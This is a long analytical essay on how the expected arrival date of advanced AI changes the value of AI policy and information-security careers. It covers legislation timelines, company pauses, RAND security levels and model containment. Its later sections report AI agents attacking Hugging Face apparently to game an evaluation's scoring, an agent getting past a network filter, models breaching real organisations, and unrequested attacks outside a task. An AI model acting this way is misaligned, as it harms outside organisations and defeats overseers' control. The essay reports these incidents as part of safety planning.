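The arrival date at which AI governance work is most valuable depends on what a policy is meant to prevent. Work on a company rule that lowers the risk of takeover is more valuable if AI arrives early, at least for people who already know the company or the regulator. Preventing coups counts as trajectory work, which the note associates with late arrival, but Taylor's own figures suggest the opposite for coups in the US. The chance of one is 9% in the 2027 scenario and about 1% in the 2045 scenario, so halving the risk would reduce it by 4.5 percentage points in the first and about 0.5 in the second. Unless a coup is much harder to prevent in the 2027 scenario, this work is more urgent than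 the note's general conclusion implies. A governance specialist who thinks the present US administration won't listen has a reason to plan for later arrival, and Delaney includes this obstacle among his arguments for long timelines.

China-related work gains the most from later arrival. The note states this explicitly, for reasons that match those Campos gave in 2022. Taylor puts the chance of extreme concentration of power through China at 5% in 2027 and 25% in 2045. The work would keep much of its value even if Chinese leadership were no worse than American leadership, since a Chinese developer would still have to avoid AI takeover.

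Hardware expertise also looks useful for later dates, because a late takeoff would depend more on chip production. It could be used to slow China's progress towards making its own advanced chips, but the value of doing so depends heavily on the disputed judgement about Chinese leadership. OscarD thought his conclusion supported denying China access to AI compute. Someone who agreed with Wei Dai would have less reason to deny access, and more reason to use hardware expertise to check compliance with rules that bind both countries.

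Information security hardly appears in the note. People who already have security skills probably have more influence if AI arrives early, because a fast takeoff makes a stolen model more dangerous and leaves less time to recover from the theft. Security can serve both kinds of impact, since the same protections might stop a rival government from copying a model and stop an AI system from copying itself out of the company.

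The argument for early direct work doesn't fit the graduate very well, because she has no record in government or at an AI company and would spend much of 2027 learning her first job. Her China training would end in 2031, too late for the earliest scenario but four years before the 2035 one. If she wants to improve the long-term future and isn't mainly trying to prevent takeover, the note gives her a further reason to train, provided she can still get access to Chinese decision-makers afterwards.

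## How quickly governments and AI companies can change their rules

The graduate's policy job scored 2 if AI arrives in 2028, on the assumption that someone who starts in government now can affect at least a few rules before then. That depends on how long governments and companies take to turn a proposal into a binding rule.

### Five AI bills from proposal to enforcement

The numbers in brackets are months since the proposal.

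| Bill | Proposed | Outcome | First main duties | First enforcement powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 21 April 2021 | Parliament approved it, 13 March 2024 (35) | 2 February 2025 (45) | 2 August 2026 (63) |
| California SB 1047 | 7 February 2024 | Governor vetoed it, 29 September 2024 (8) | None | None |
| California SB 53 | 7 January 2025 | Signed 29 September 2025 (9) | 1 January 2026 (12) | 1 January 2026 (12) |
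| New York RAISE Act | 5 March 2025 | Signed 19 December 2025 (9) | 1 January 2027 (22) | 1 January 2027 (22) |
| Illinois SB 315 | 11 May 2026 | Signed 6 July 2026 (2) | 1 January 2027 (8) | 1 January 2027 (8) |

The EU was much slower than the American states. Work on its AI Act began with a first Commission communication in 2018, before the law was proposed, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act implementation timeline* (2025). The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2024) shows almost three years between the Commission's proposal and the Parliament's final vote. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* puts the start of enforcement more than two years after the vote. Many reports gave an earlier date for the enforcement powers, but the law firm Simmons & Simmons disputed that date in *Enforcement of the EU AI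 Act*.

Lawmakers can also delay a law after adopting it. In July 2026, the EU postponed the duties for many high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Those duties will start 79 months after the law was proposed.

California needed two attempts to regulate the most advanced AI models. After Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he convened a working group to propose a framework for these models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The group's June 2025 report informed SB 53, which the law firm Wilson Sonsini called a pared-back successor to SB 1047 in *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025). The state took 23 months from the introduction of SB 1047 to impose any duties. The final text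 came together quickly, though, with the last amendments made on 5 September 2025, just over three weeks before Newsom signed the bill, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing its text with a near-verbatim copy of California's weaker law. Legislators negotiated a few stronger measures back in, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). The proposal date in the table comes from an encyclopedia article, *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*.

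Illinois was the fastest. SB 315 started in January 2025 as a bill on predatory loans, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026), so its filing date doesn't show when the AI proposal was introduced. An amendment filed on 11 May 2026 seems to have added the AI text. The bill had passed both houses 18 days later, with a vote of 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

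Illinois could move that fast because it borrowed most of its text from California and New York, where politicians and companies had spent almost two years arguing over it. But Illinois went further than either. The largest developers must hire an independent auditor every year and face penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The audits and the duty to maintain a safety framework start only in January 2028, 20 months after the amendment, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Lighter duties, such as filing disclosures and protecting whistleblowers, start in 2027.

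A state bill written in January 2027 that moved at the pace of these three laws would impose its first duties between September 2027 and November 2028. A law that moved at the EU's pace would impose its first duties in October 2030, and its first enforcement powers would begin in spring 2032. Greenblatt's spring forecast gave a 25% chance of fully automated AI research by about September 2028. On his figures, even a slow state law would probably be in force before AI research is fully automated, but there is about an even chance that full automation would come before the EU-style law could be enforced.

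These figures are too optimistic for a typical bill, because four of the five became law. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports a trade association's count of 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 (about 12%) were enacted. In Utah, a Republican's bill on advanced AI cleared a House committee without dissent and then died in the state senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the White House had written to the senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed". The graduate can use lead time to estimate when a successful bill would start to work, but she still has to multiply the bill's value by the chance that it succeeds.

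### Congress after the summer of 2026

Congress has passed nothing comparable. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On 23 July, they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and incident reports from the largest developers. A week earlier, Hugging Face had disclosed that AI agents had attacked it.

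Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled by the end of September and that it was unclear whether the negotiators could introduce a bill before the November election. A serious incident and several drafts had not led to a law.

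Democrats then won both houses. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Sponsors of unfinished bills will have to reintroduce them when the new Congress meets in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it does not override stricter state laws, and that she may go ahead without Obernolte.

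In early December, lawmakers still had no clear consensus on what a final law should contain, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). President Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the AI industry. If every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto, so a strict federal law before January 2029 would probably need his agreement.

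### Campos's claim about national policy

Campos was 70% confident that national policy would have no strong positive effect if AGI arrives before 2030. An example of a strong effect would be forcing companies to isolate their best models during training.

No law in the table comes close to that. The state laws require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and Illinois adds audits. The EU can fine developers of general-purpose models, but it hasn't told them to isolate their models. Isolating models is also hard for companies that want to do it. In September 2026, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India.

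The US government came closest to a strong national measure by using a power it already had. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain an export licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could use its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials acted days after the launch because a company that CNN identified as Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic took both models offline worldwide. The department withdrew the order on 30 June.

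The order was binding and about as intrusive as Campos's example, but it restricted the use of finished models, not their training. It lasted 18 days, and people disagree about whether it did any good. Anthropic said the order was based on a misunderstanding, and critics said it gave Chinese developers time to catch up. Calling its effect strongly positive would be generous, so the claim has held so far.

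Campos's reasons have held up less well. He thought public opinion would need more than seven years to shift, but less than four years later, 64% of Americans in an AP-NORC poll said AI was developing "too fast". Neither this figure nor the exit poll's measures worry about losing control of AI, because some of the concern is about jobs or electricity bills, and the exit poll asked about AI and data centres together. Still, politicians now have voters who want them to act on AI.

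The claim could also fail before 2030. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a company's development or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", a power at least as strong as the one Campos described. Congress would have to pass the bill, Trump would have to sign it or Congress override his veto, and the Secretary would have to use the power well. A new president could sign it in 2029, but that would leave less than a year for it to take effect. Three years remain, and the record so far gives little reason to move far from 70%.

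Even so, the claim doesn't imply that people should avoid national policy, because a law that requires much less than forced isolation can still be worth working on.

### Rules that companies set for themselves

Companies changed their own rules several times in 2026, usually within weeks.

| Change in 2026 | Apparent cause | Outcome by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause, 24 February | Competition | New policy replaced the pledge |
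| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks, announced 18 August | Attack on Hugging Face | Largest planned run went ahead on 28 August |
| Anthropic pauses its riskier training environments, announced 31 August | Breaches during its own security tests | Pause lasted several weeks |
| Anthropic and OpenAI promise to host outside evaluators, September | Incidents and calls to slow down | No law holds them to it |
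| OpenAI pauses more work on its most capable models, by 25 September | Further incidents with agents | OpenAI gave no end date when it announced the pause |
| Six companies sign the White House accord, 29 September | Incidents and pressure for regulation | First deadlines at the end of December |

None of these changes was legally binding, and the first row shows that a company can weaken a voluntary commitment. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had committed the company to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The February 2026 version dropped that commitment for cases where Anthropic lacks a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The original promise had lasted less than two and a half years. Someone who joined Anthropic in 2023 to strengthen it could have succeeded and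 then seen their work undone, as Campos's reader had warned could happen with costly rules that companies adopt voluntarily.

The pauses were more substantial because they stopped work that was worth a lot of money. OpenAI found on 20 July 2026 that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, and it announced the two-week pause 29 days later. It may have responded faster in September. The Press Trust of India traced the wider pause to the agent that got past the network filter on 20 September, which would mean OpenAI stopped within five days. The Associated Press linked the same pause to agents that had probed US government sites over the summer, which would mean the response took longer.

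In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that OpenAI would match it. METR's study of Anthropic suggests that such access can change people's forecasts, but future management could end the arrangement.

Six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each agreed to monitor its models during training and use, set up an internal team to check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and have independent directors review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism.

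On 3 December the companies agreed to have the internal team and the auditor in place by 31 December 2026 and minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). If they meet these dates, they will have gone from signing to working controls in about four months, a third of the time SB 53 took, and will have an auditor in place before Illinois starts requiring audits in 2028.

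Prior advocacy contributed more to the laws than to the pauses. Three advocacy groups, Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, sponsored SB 53 (California Legislature, *SB 53*), which became law almost a year before the attack on Hugging Face. Illinois also passed its bill before the attack, in May 2026, though this was a month after Anthropic said its Mythos model was too good at hacking for a general release. The pauses followed incidents within weeks.

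The incidents and earlier work by advocates and legislators probably both contributed to the accord. The incidents explain why the companies met Trump in September, but outside audits were already in the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act. That earlier work had made the idea familiar enough to go into a one-page agreement.

### Why a crisis favours people who are ready

Most of a bill's lead time is spent convincing people that it is urgent and overcoming opposition. In Illinois, where much of that argument was already over, the legislature needed less than three weeks. A crisis can also shorten the process, because opponents find it harder to ask for delay and leaders make time in the schedule. But a crisis doesn't produce a workable text or people who understand it, so officials use whatever is already available.

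The June order, for example, didn't need a new law, because Commerce could apply its existing export licensing rules to a model. News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) reports that Anthropic's officials travelled to Washington for talks after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued the order. Commerce's export control bureau assessed the risks of the models reaching the wrong hands, and Lutnick withdrew the order after less than three weeks.

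Everyone who influenced events in those weeks already had a senior job at Anthropic or in the government. If Anthropic was right that officials had misunderstood the flaw, one technically skilled person at Commerce might have narrowed the order before it went out. A graduate who was still studying or had joined a different department that month could have done almost nothing.

Some officials now plan for the next AI incident. In November 2026, members of both parties in the House started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. According to Lau and colleagues, it will act as a rapid-response body after AI failures and draw on its members' existing contacts in industry, government and the intelligence community.

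A rough calculation with invented figures shows why early drafting is so valuable. Suppose each year brings a 30% chance of a crisis that makes Congress willing, for about two months, to pass an AI law, and that writing a good bill takes six months. Someone who starts writing when the crisis begins will finish too late, but someone who has a bill ready in January 2027 has a 51% chance (1 − 0.7²) of at least one such crisis by the end of 2028. Congress's inaction after the summer of 2026 suggests that many incidents don't make it willing to act. At 10% a year, the chance falls to 19%, which could still justify six months of one person's work.

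Ready-made texts can also make a law weaker. When Hochul wanted something milder than the RAISE Act, she had California's law at hand, and the two states ended up with similar rules. The Senate draft would have let the federal government block models, but it would also have overridden state AI laws. People who want a strict law in a crisis therefore need a strict draft that legislators have already seen, since the industry will probably have its own draft.

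### Ways into policy work

The graduate's lead time adds to the bill's. These are typical lengths for American routes, and the dates assume that she applies in early 2027 and starts any degree that autumn.

| Route | Usual length | When she could start policy work full time |
|---|---|---|
| Junior post in a legislature or agency | No further training, but months of applications | 2027 |
| Policy fellowship | One to two years, mostly spent on the job | Late 2027 or 2028 |
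| Master's degree in public policy | Two years | 2029 |
| Law degree | Three years | 2030 |
| Doctorate | Four to six years | 2031 to 2033 |

Fellowships are often the quickest way into policy work for people with technical skills. TechCongress places technologists in congressional offices for about a year, and the Horizon Fellowship places people with expertise in emerging technology in government offices and think tanks for up to two years. Fellows can work on a bill during their first months. Some programmes are open only to people who have already studied for years. The American Association for the Advancement of Science, for example, normally requires a doctorate for its science policy fellowships.

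A junior post starts sooner but may not involve AI at first. New staff in a congressional office often answer letters and phones, and it can take them two years or more to get responsibility for a subject. The change of control in January 2027 may shorten that wait for Democrats, because new committee chairs will need staff and many of the chairs have promised AI hearings. A graduate with Republican contacts may do better in the executive branch, where Trump's officials remain until January 2029.

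If she took the master's degree and then worked on a state bill that moved as fast as the three state laws, the bill's first duties would take effect between early 2030 and spring 2031. If she got a relevant job in mid-2027 and started on a bill immediately, they would take effect between early 2028 and spring 2029. The degree would therefore delay her work by two years, at a time when Lifland and Greenblatt think there may be little time left. On the Forecasting Research Institute's forecast, that delay matters little, and the degree might get her a better job for the following twenty years.

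### Which governance jobs gain from early arrival

If AI arrives early, work by people who already write or apply safety rules at AI companies becomes more valuable. The accord's signatories must design controls by the end of January 2027, and a few employees will decide how often a monitor runs and who can stop a training run. Their choices can take effect within weeks. The main danger is that companies will reverse them, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause, but if AI arrives in 2028, a rule that lasts two years will have done most of its good. Auditors' work also becomes more valuable, because the accord creates demand for it a year before Illinois does.

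Senior officials also gain, especially those who control existing powers. The June order took days, while a new federal power would need an act of Congress. On 4 October, Trump announced a task force of senior officials that is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Its deadline is therefore the start of February 2027, so anyone who wants to change its advice needs access to its members now.

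If advanced AI arrives early, it becomes more valuable to draft laws quickly, partly because one state's law can influence others. California's wording shaped New York's law within months and Illinois's within a year. If someone improves a clause on reporting incidents in early 2027, several states may adopt it before 2029, but an equally good clause finished in 2029 could come after the period when it was needed.

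Junior candidates lose the most. The graduate's policy job deserves its score of 2 in the 2028 column only if she joins an office that is already writing AI rules. If she takes an unrelated post and has no prospect of moving soon, a score close to zero would be more realistic. That weakens the case for taking the first policy job available and strengthens the case for applying widely but accepting only a post close to AI policy.

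New institutions may also take too long to become useful if transformative AI arrives soon. The EU established its AI Office in January 2024, but the office did not get its main enforcement powers until August 2026, about 30 months later. If Congress created an AI safety agency in early 2028 and it developed at the same pace, it would get its powers in the second half of 2030. Someone who expects transformative AI in 2028 would therefore do better to help an existing department use the powers it has. But if transformative AI arrives in 2040, the agency would have had almost a decade to hire experts and learn from its mistakes, and designing it in 2027 might have done more good than spending that year revising a company's policy.

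## Information security and the time needed to protect AI models

California's SB 53 requires the company that develops a model to publish a safety plan and report incidents. Someone who steals the weights can run the same model without doing either, and can remove the developer's safeguards. Most rules for AI companies are therefore worth less if security specialists can't protect the weights in time.

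### What a thief gains

Training a leading model takes data, expertise and a great deal of compute. Anyone who copies the weights gets the result of that investment at once, as Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) explained in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report for the research organisation RAND. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra (RAND, 2024). The thief still needs compute to run the model and a description of its architecture, or basic structure, though it may be possible to infer the architecture from the weights.

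The developer's safety training offers little protection after a theft. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars. Palisade's Jeffrey Ladish described this in a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, and said he expected anyone willing to steal a model to be less careful with it than the company that built it.

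A theft can make the original developer less careful too. Suppose a company is nine months ahead of its rivals and plans to spend three of those months testing a dangerous model. If a rival steals the model on the first day of testing, the company loses the lead that gave it time for those tests.

The harm from the theft of a model depends on how long the thief would otherwise have waited for an equally good one. In October 2026, the best open models were only about half a year behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities, so stealing a closed model for hacking might bring misuse forward by months. But if AI is automating AI research, a six-month lead would cover much more progress than it does today, so a theft would matter more.

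Rivals can also steal ideas. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), the methods that improve AI are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and an employee can pass some of them on in a brief conversation. A rival with plenty of chips might get much of what it wants by stealing these methods.

Weights are easier to protect because they are so large. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, points out that nobody can memorise terabytes of numbers and that moving them unnoticed is hard. A physical limit on how fast data can leave a building makes stealing them harder still. A two-terabyte file would take 23 days to copy at one megabyte a second, but more than six years at ten kilobytes a second. However, ten kilobytes a second is only about 1,700 English words a second, which is too slow for a popular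 chatbot. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought such limits extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

### RAND's five security levels

Nevo and colleagues sorted protection into five security levels (SLs) according to the attackers that a system can probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
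| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and dishonest employees | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Limits on output built into hardware |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers of security |

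In the report, Nevo and colleagues wrote that developing and deploying the measures needed against the most capable attackers "may take significant time (e.g., five years)". This is the source of the widely quoted claim that SL5 would take five years, though they gave the figure only as an example. They also weren't sure that anyone would start the work unprompted. Ladish, who repeated the figure, said he didn't know whether it was right.

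They were more definite about their urgent recommendations, and thought a company could carry out most of them within about a year if it prioritized them. These included keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, reducing the number of people with access, and paying outside experts to try to steal the weights.

RAND also said that reaching SL5 was not possible in 2024 and would probably require help from national security agencies. Its experts disagreed widely about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state that made the theft a top priority. So even a company that completed every SL5 measure couldn't be sure it was secure.

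### Progress since 2024

Ladish guessed in early 2024 that most leading AI companies were between SL2 and SL3. He had seen Anthropic's security staff grow from two part-timers in 2022 to a few dozen people. But in *Security*, a May 2025 talk on the website of the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops, which falls short even of SL2.

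The main attempt to reach the highest level is the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project that began in March 2025. Its contributors include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out its first draft standard in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They want AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. The standard is meant to protect against attackers equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

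Under the draft, a company would develop its models on a network with no outside connections. The weights would stay in smaller enclaves within that network, each in a single building, where computers run only approved code. Staff would have to carry large amounts of data between buildings on encrypted drives. Companies might then be unable to train one model across several sites, at least with current methods.

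Work on some of these measures has to start years in advance. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on a separate processor to keep the model's memory isolated, and the threat models for commercial chips exclude physical attacks. An AI company that wants more secure chips in 2029 has to persuade the manufacturer before the design is final. Shielding for buildings also needs early planning, because adding it after construction is more expensive and sometimes impossible.

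RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) gives a more optimistic assessment of a narrower task. It argues that builders could use proven technology to start now on SL5 facilities that run finished models but can't be used to train new ones. These would have few connections, fixed software and restricted access, so RAND recommends them mainly for national security and emergency response.

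Government standards are at an early stage. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a July draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), looks for gaps in the security of AI data centres. The law firm Wiley notes in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that the draft carries out part of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. A NIST workshop agenda (2026) lists talks on a RAND standard for SL3, the Task Force's SL5 standard and a framework from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

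Companies have also done some of the technical groundwork. Confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted except inside a protected part of the processor, was the hardest of RAND's urgent recommendations. The security firm Irregular has published a white paper with Anthropic on using it to run AI models. But none of these documents shows that a company has reached SL4 or SL5, and the AI Futures Project still doubted in August 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI could keep out AI agents.

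### Quick measures and slow ones

The lead times are short for some security work and very long for the rest.

| Work | Lead time | Ready |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's urgent measures, started in January 2027 | About one year | Early 2028 |
| The SL5 Task Force's preparations | Under way since March 2025 | 2028 or 2029, if it meets its target |
| SL5 started from nothing in January 2027 | Five years, on RAND's example | Early 2032 |

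Thiergart and colleagues say a primary use of SL5, the strongest level of protection, is to secure a company approaching fully automated AI research. Lifland's median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher is 2027, so on his forecast SL5 will arrive a year or two after companies first need it. Greenblatt's spring figures are less alarming, and imply about a 60% chance that full automation comes after the end of 2029.

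Early arrival still makes the quick measures very valuable. Few people can do the work, because the combination of security skills and AI expertise is relatively rare even inside the leading companies, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI security*. Protection is weak enough that ordinary good practice would close important gaps. People with opposite views on policy also want better security. In 80,000 Hours' *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025), Tantum Collins discusses information security as a rare AI issue that unifies everyone. People who want the United States to stay ahead need to keep the weights from China, while those who want a pause need to know that a thief won't continue developing the paused model. Even Wei Dai, who might slightly prefer a future led by the Chinese Communist Party, would presumably not want criminals to have the weights.

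However, if the main danger is theft by a top intelligence agency, the quick measures may only delay it. To illustrate how this affects the choice between quick and slow work, using invented figures, suppose the yearly chance of theft is 30% with present security, 20% with the quick measures and 5% at SL5. Suppose also that theft matters most during the two years when AI is taking over AI research.

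| Chance of theft if the critical years are | 2028–29 | 2032–33 |
|---|---|---|
| Present security | 51% | 51% |
| Quick measures, ready in 2028 | 36% | 36% |
| SL5, ready in 2032 | 51% | 10% |

The quick measures lower the risk by 15 percentage points in both cases, and SL5 lowers it by 41 points in the later case only. Working on SL5 is therefore better unless the probability of the early case is above about 64%. The threshold stays the same if companies would have adopted the quick measures by 2032 anyway, because in the later case SL5 then adds less and work on the quick measures adds nothing. Lifland's forecast implies that most specialists should do the quick work first, while the Forecasting Research Institute's implies that they should design buildings and chips for SL5.

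This threshold could change a lot depending on which experts are right. If SL3 is enough to stop everyone, the slow work adds little. If nothing can stop a determined state, SL5 is much less valuable than the table shows, but the quick measures remain useful against criminals and employees.

A company can pursue several priorities at once more easily than one person can. RAND generally recommended finishing one security level before paying for the next, but advised companies that need several levels within a few years to begin the slowest measures immediately. A data centre designed in 2027 may hold the company's best model in 2030, so a security architect's work now can affect how well models are protected years later.

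### Attackers and defenders if AI arrives late

If advanced AI arrives later, companies will have more time to protect themselves, but attackers will also have better AI. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, measures models' cyber capabilities by their time horizon, the length of task (in human experts' time) that a model can complete with a given reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had lowered its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, measured at 80% reliability. If the trend continued for a year, the horizon would become 2.8 times as long at the first rate and 5.9 times as long at the second. Over the five years that SL5 might take, it would become about 180 times as long at the first rate and 7,000 times as long at the second.

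AISI warns that its curve isn't a prediction, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 have already "substantially exceeded" the faster trend. The Decoder reports in *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* that a newer version of Mythos was the first model to complete all of AISI's simulated attacks. The simulations are easier than attacks on a well-defended company, though. AISI says they lack active defenders and don't penalize models for setting off alarms.

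In September 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical cyber level, the highest in its safety framework. It had first treated a model as High, the level below, only seven months earlier. The public version of Astra refuses advanced hacking requests, but a thief with the weights could probably remove the refusals. The release restrictions therefore depend on keeping the weights secure, which makes protecting them valuable now, even if AI advances no further.

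Defenders can use the same models. Before releasing a version of Mythos to the public, Anthropic worked with a small group of partners to find and repair flaws in critical software. It isn't clear whether attackers or defenders will gain more from such models overall. As models get better at hacking, physically isolating the weights should keep more of its value than software defences do, because an isolated system has no network connection through which a model could send data out. A model might still persuade or bribe an employee, or exploit a mistake in how the company moves files.

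Commercial incentives will probably produce some of this protection even without people motivated by AI risk. Model weights are valuable property, and Ladish thought this would be enough to get companies to SL3 and perhaps some to SL4. He didn't expect it to get them to SL5, which he guessed would cost about a third of an AI company's budget. A company that spent that much would fall behind competitors that didn't. If he is right, an engineer who expects advanced AI to arrive late should work on the parts of SL5 that companies won't pay for, rather than on the lower levels, which they will pay for anyway.

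Governments could change these incentives. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposed a national programme covering hardware, software, personnel, facilities and support across all four. IFP, the think tank that published the proposal, called for government agencies to coordinate the work over two to three years. IFP's *Speed for Security Bargain for AI Data Centers* suggests giving data centres a faster connection to the electricity grid if they adopt strong security. That could work well even without much public money, because companies short of power would have a reason to build securely from the start. Companies may also need government help to vet staff, since Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private background checks are enough against the most capable states.

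### Keeping models in

Until 2026, most plans for AI security focused on keeping thieves out. The 2024 RAND report dealt only with the theft and copying of model weights. In June 2026, 80,000 Hours still thought that AI systems couldn't yet carry out sophisticated attacks from start to finish without human help.

The events of that summer are hard to reconcile with this. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a security evaluation. METR's investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents took part, apparently to learn how the evaluation was scored. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported. Both companies then paused some of their work.

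AISI then tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web, the model completed an unrequested attack on simulated targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. One comparison doesn't establish a trend, but it gives no sign that such attacks become rarer as models improve.

Some defences against theft, such as an isolated network or a rule that two people must approve sensitive operations, also help to contain a model. Thiergart and colleagues count misaligned models (those pursuing goals their developers didn't intend) as a kind of insider threat, though their first draft contains no measures aimed specifically at such models. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes strong security and containment together as necessary for a safe future.

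Some of the best protections for model weights do little to contain the model itself. If outgoing data were limited to ten kilobytes a second, stealing the weights would take years, but a model could still send a harmful message to another company in less than a second. An AI agent also needs access to code and tools to do its job, and can act faster than the people watching it. Containment therefore requires close control over what an agent may do, as well as over how much data can be sent out.

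The incidents gave security specialists a second job without making the first less important. Containment is also better suited than SL5 to an early arrival of transformative AI, because much of the work can start immediately. If a test environment has a connection it shouldn't have, a competent engineer can find and remove it in days or weeks. Specialists who expect transformative AI before 2029 can do more by checking test environments and monitoring agents than by designing a building that opens in 2031. In the longer term, specialists will need defences that still work against models much better at hacking than their overseers, and nobody has shown that such defences exist.

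### Whether security helps companies race or hide

Some people who worry about AI hesitate to work on information security because it makes AI companies stronger. If nobody can steal a company's models, the company keeps more of the profit from building them, which could encourage it to build them faster. If a small group later uses AI to seize power, good security will also make it harder for anyone else to obtain the same models.

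Poor security can also speed up a race, because a leading company has little reason to slow down if its rivals can copy its latest model during the delay. 80,000 Hours argues that countries will struggle to agree on a pause unless each can verify what the others are building and running, which takes security engineers who can design checks that a national government can't evade. Protecting model weights probably makes a slowdown easier to arrange, but it won't cause one by itself.

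The worry about concealment is more serious. A company can guard its weights and still publish its safety tests, report its incidents and admit outside evaluators. Protecting ideas requires more secrecy, because the company has to restrict what its employees write and say. The Task Force's draft would subject the most trusted staff to intensive monitoring and restrict what they do after leaving, which could discourage them from reporting dangers. Anthropic's redactions to METR's study are an example of the tension between protecting information and disclosing it.

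A security specialist can reduce this problem by insisting on protected channels to regulators when she designs the monitoring. She can also work on shared standards, or at an institute that tests many companies' models, which strengthens any single competitor less than working for it would.

### How long it takes to enter the field

Experienced security engineers need less lead time than anyone else considered so far. 80,000 Hours advises them to apply for jobs immediately, without further training, and says they might be hired sooner than they expect. They can learn the AI they need by themselves or at work, or attend a week-long bootcamp for an introduction. Demand is greatest for people who know infrastructure security, hardware or verification, and *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist* mentions grants for people changing careers.

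Someone who applies in January 2027 could therefore be useful before the end of that year, which is early enough to help with RAND's urgent measures under almost any forecast of AI timelines. But 80,000 Hours warns that some of this work will soon stop being useful because AI changes so fast. That matters less for someone who expects advanced AI to arrive early.

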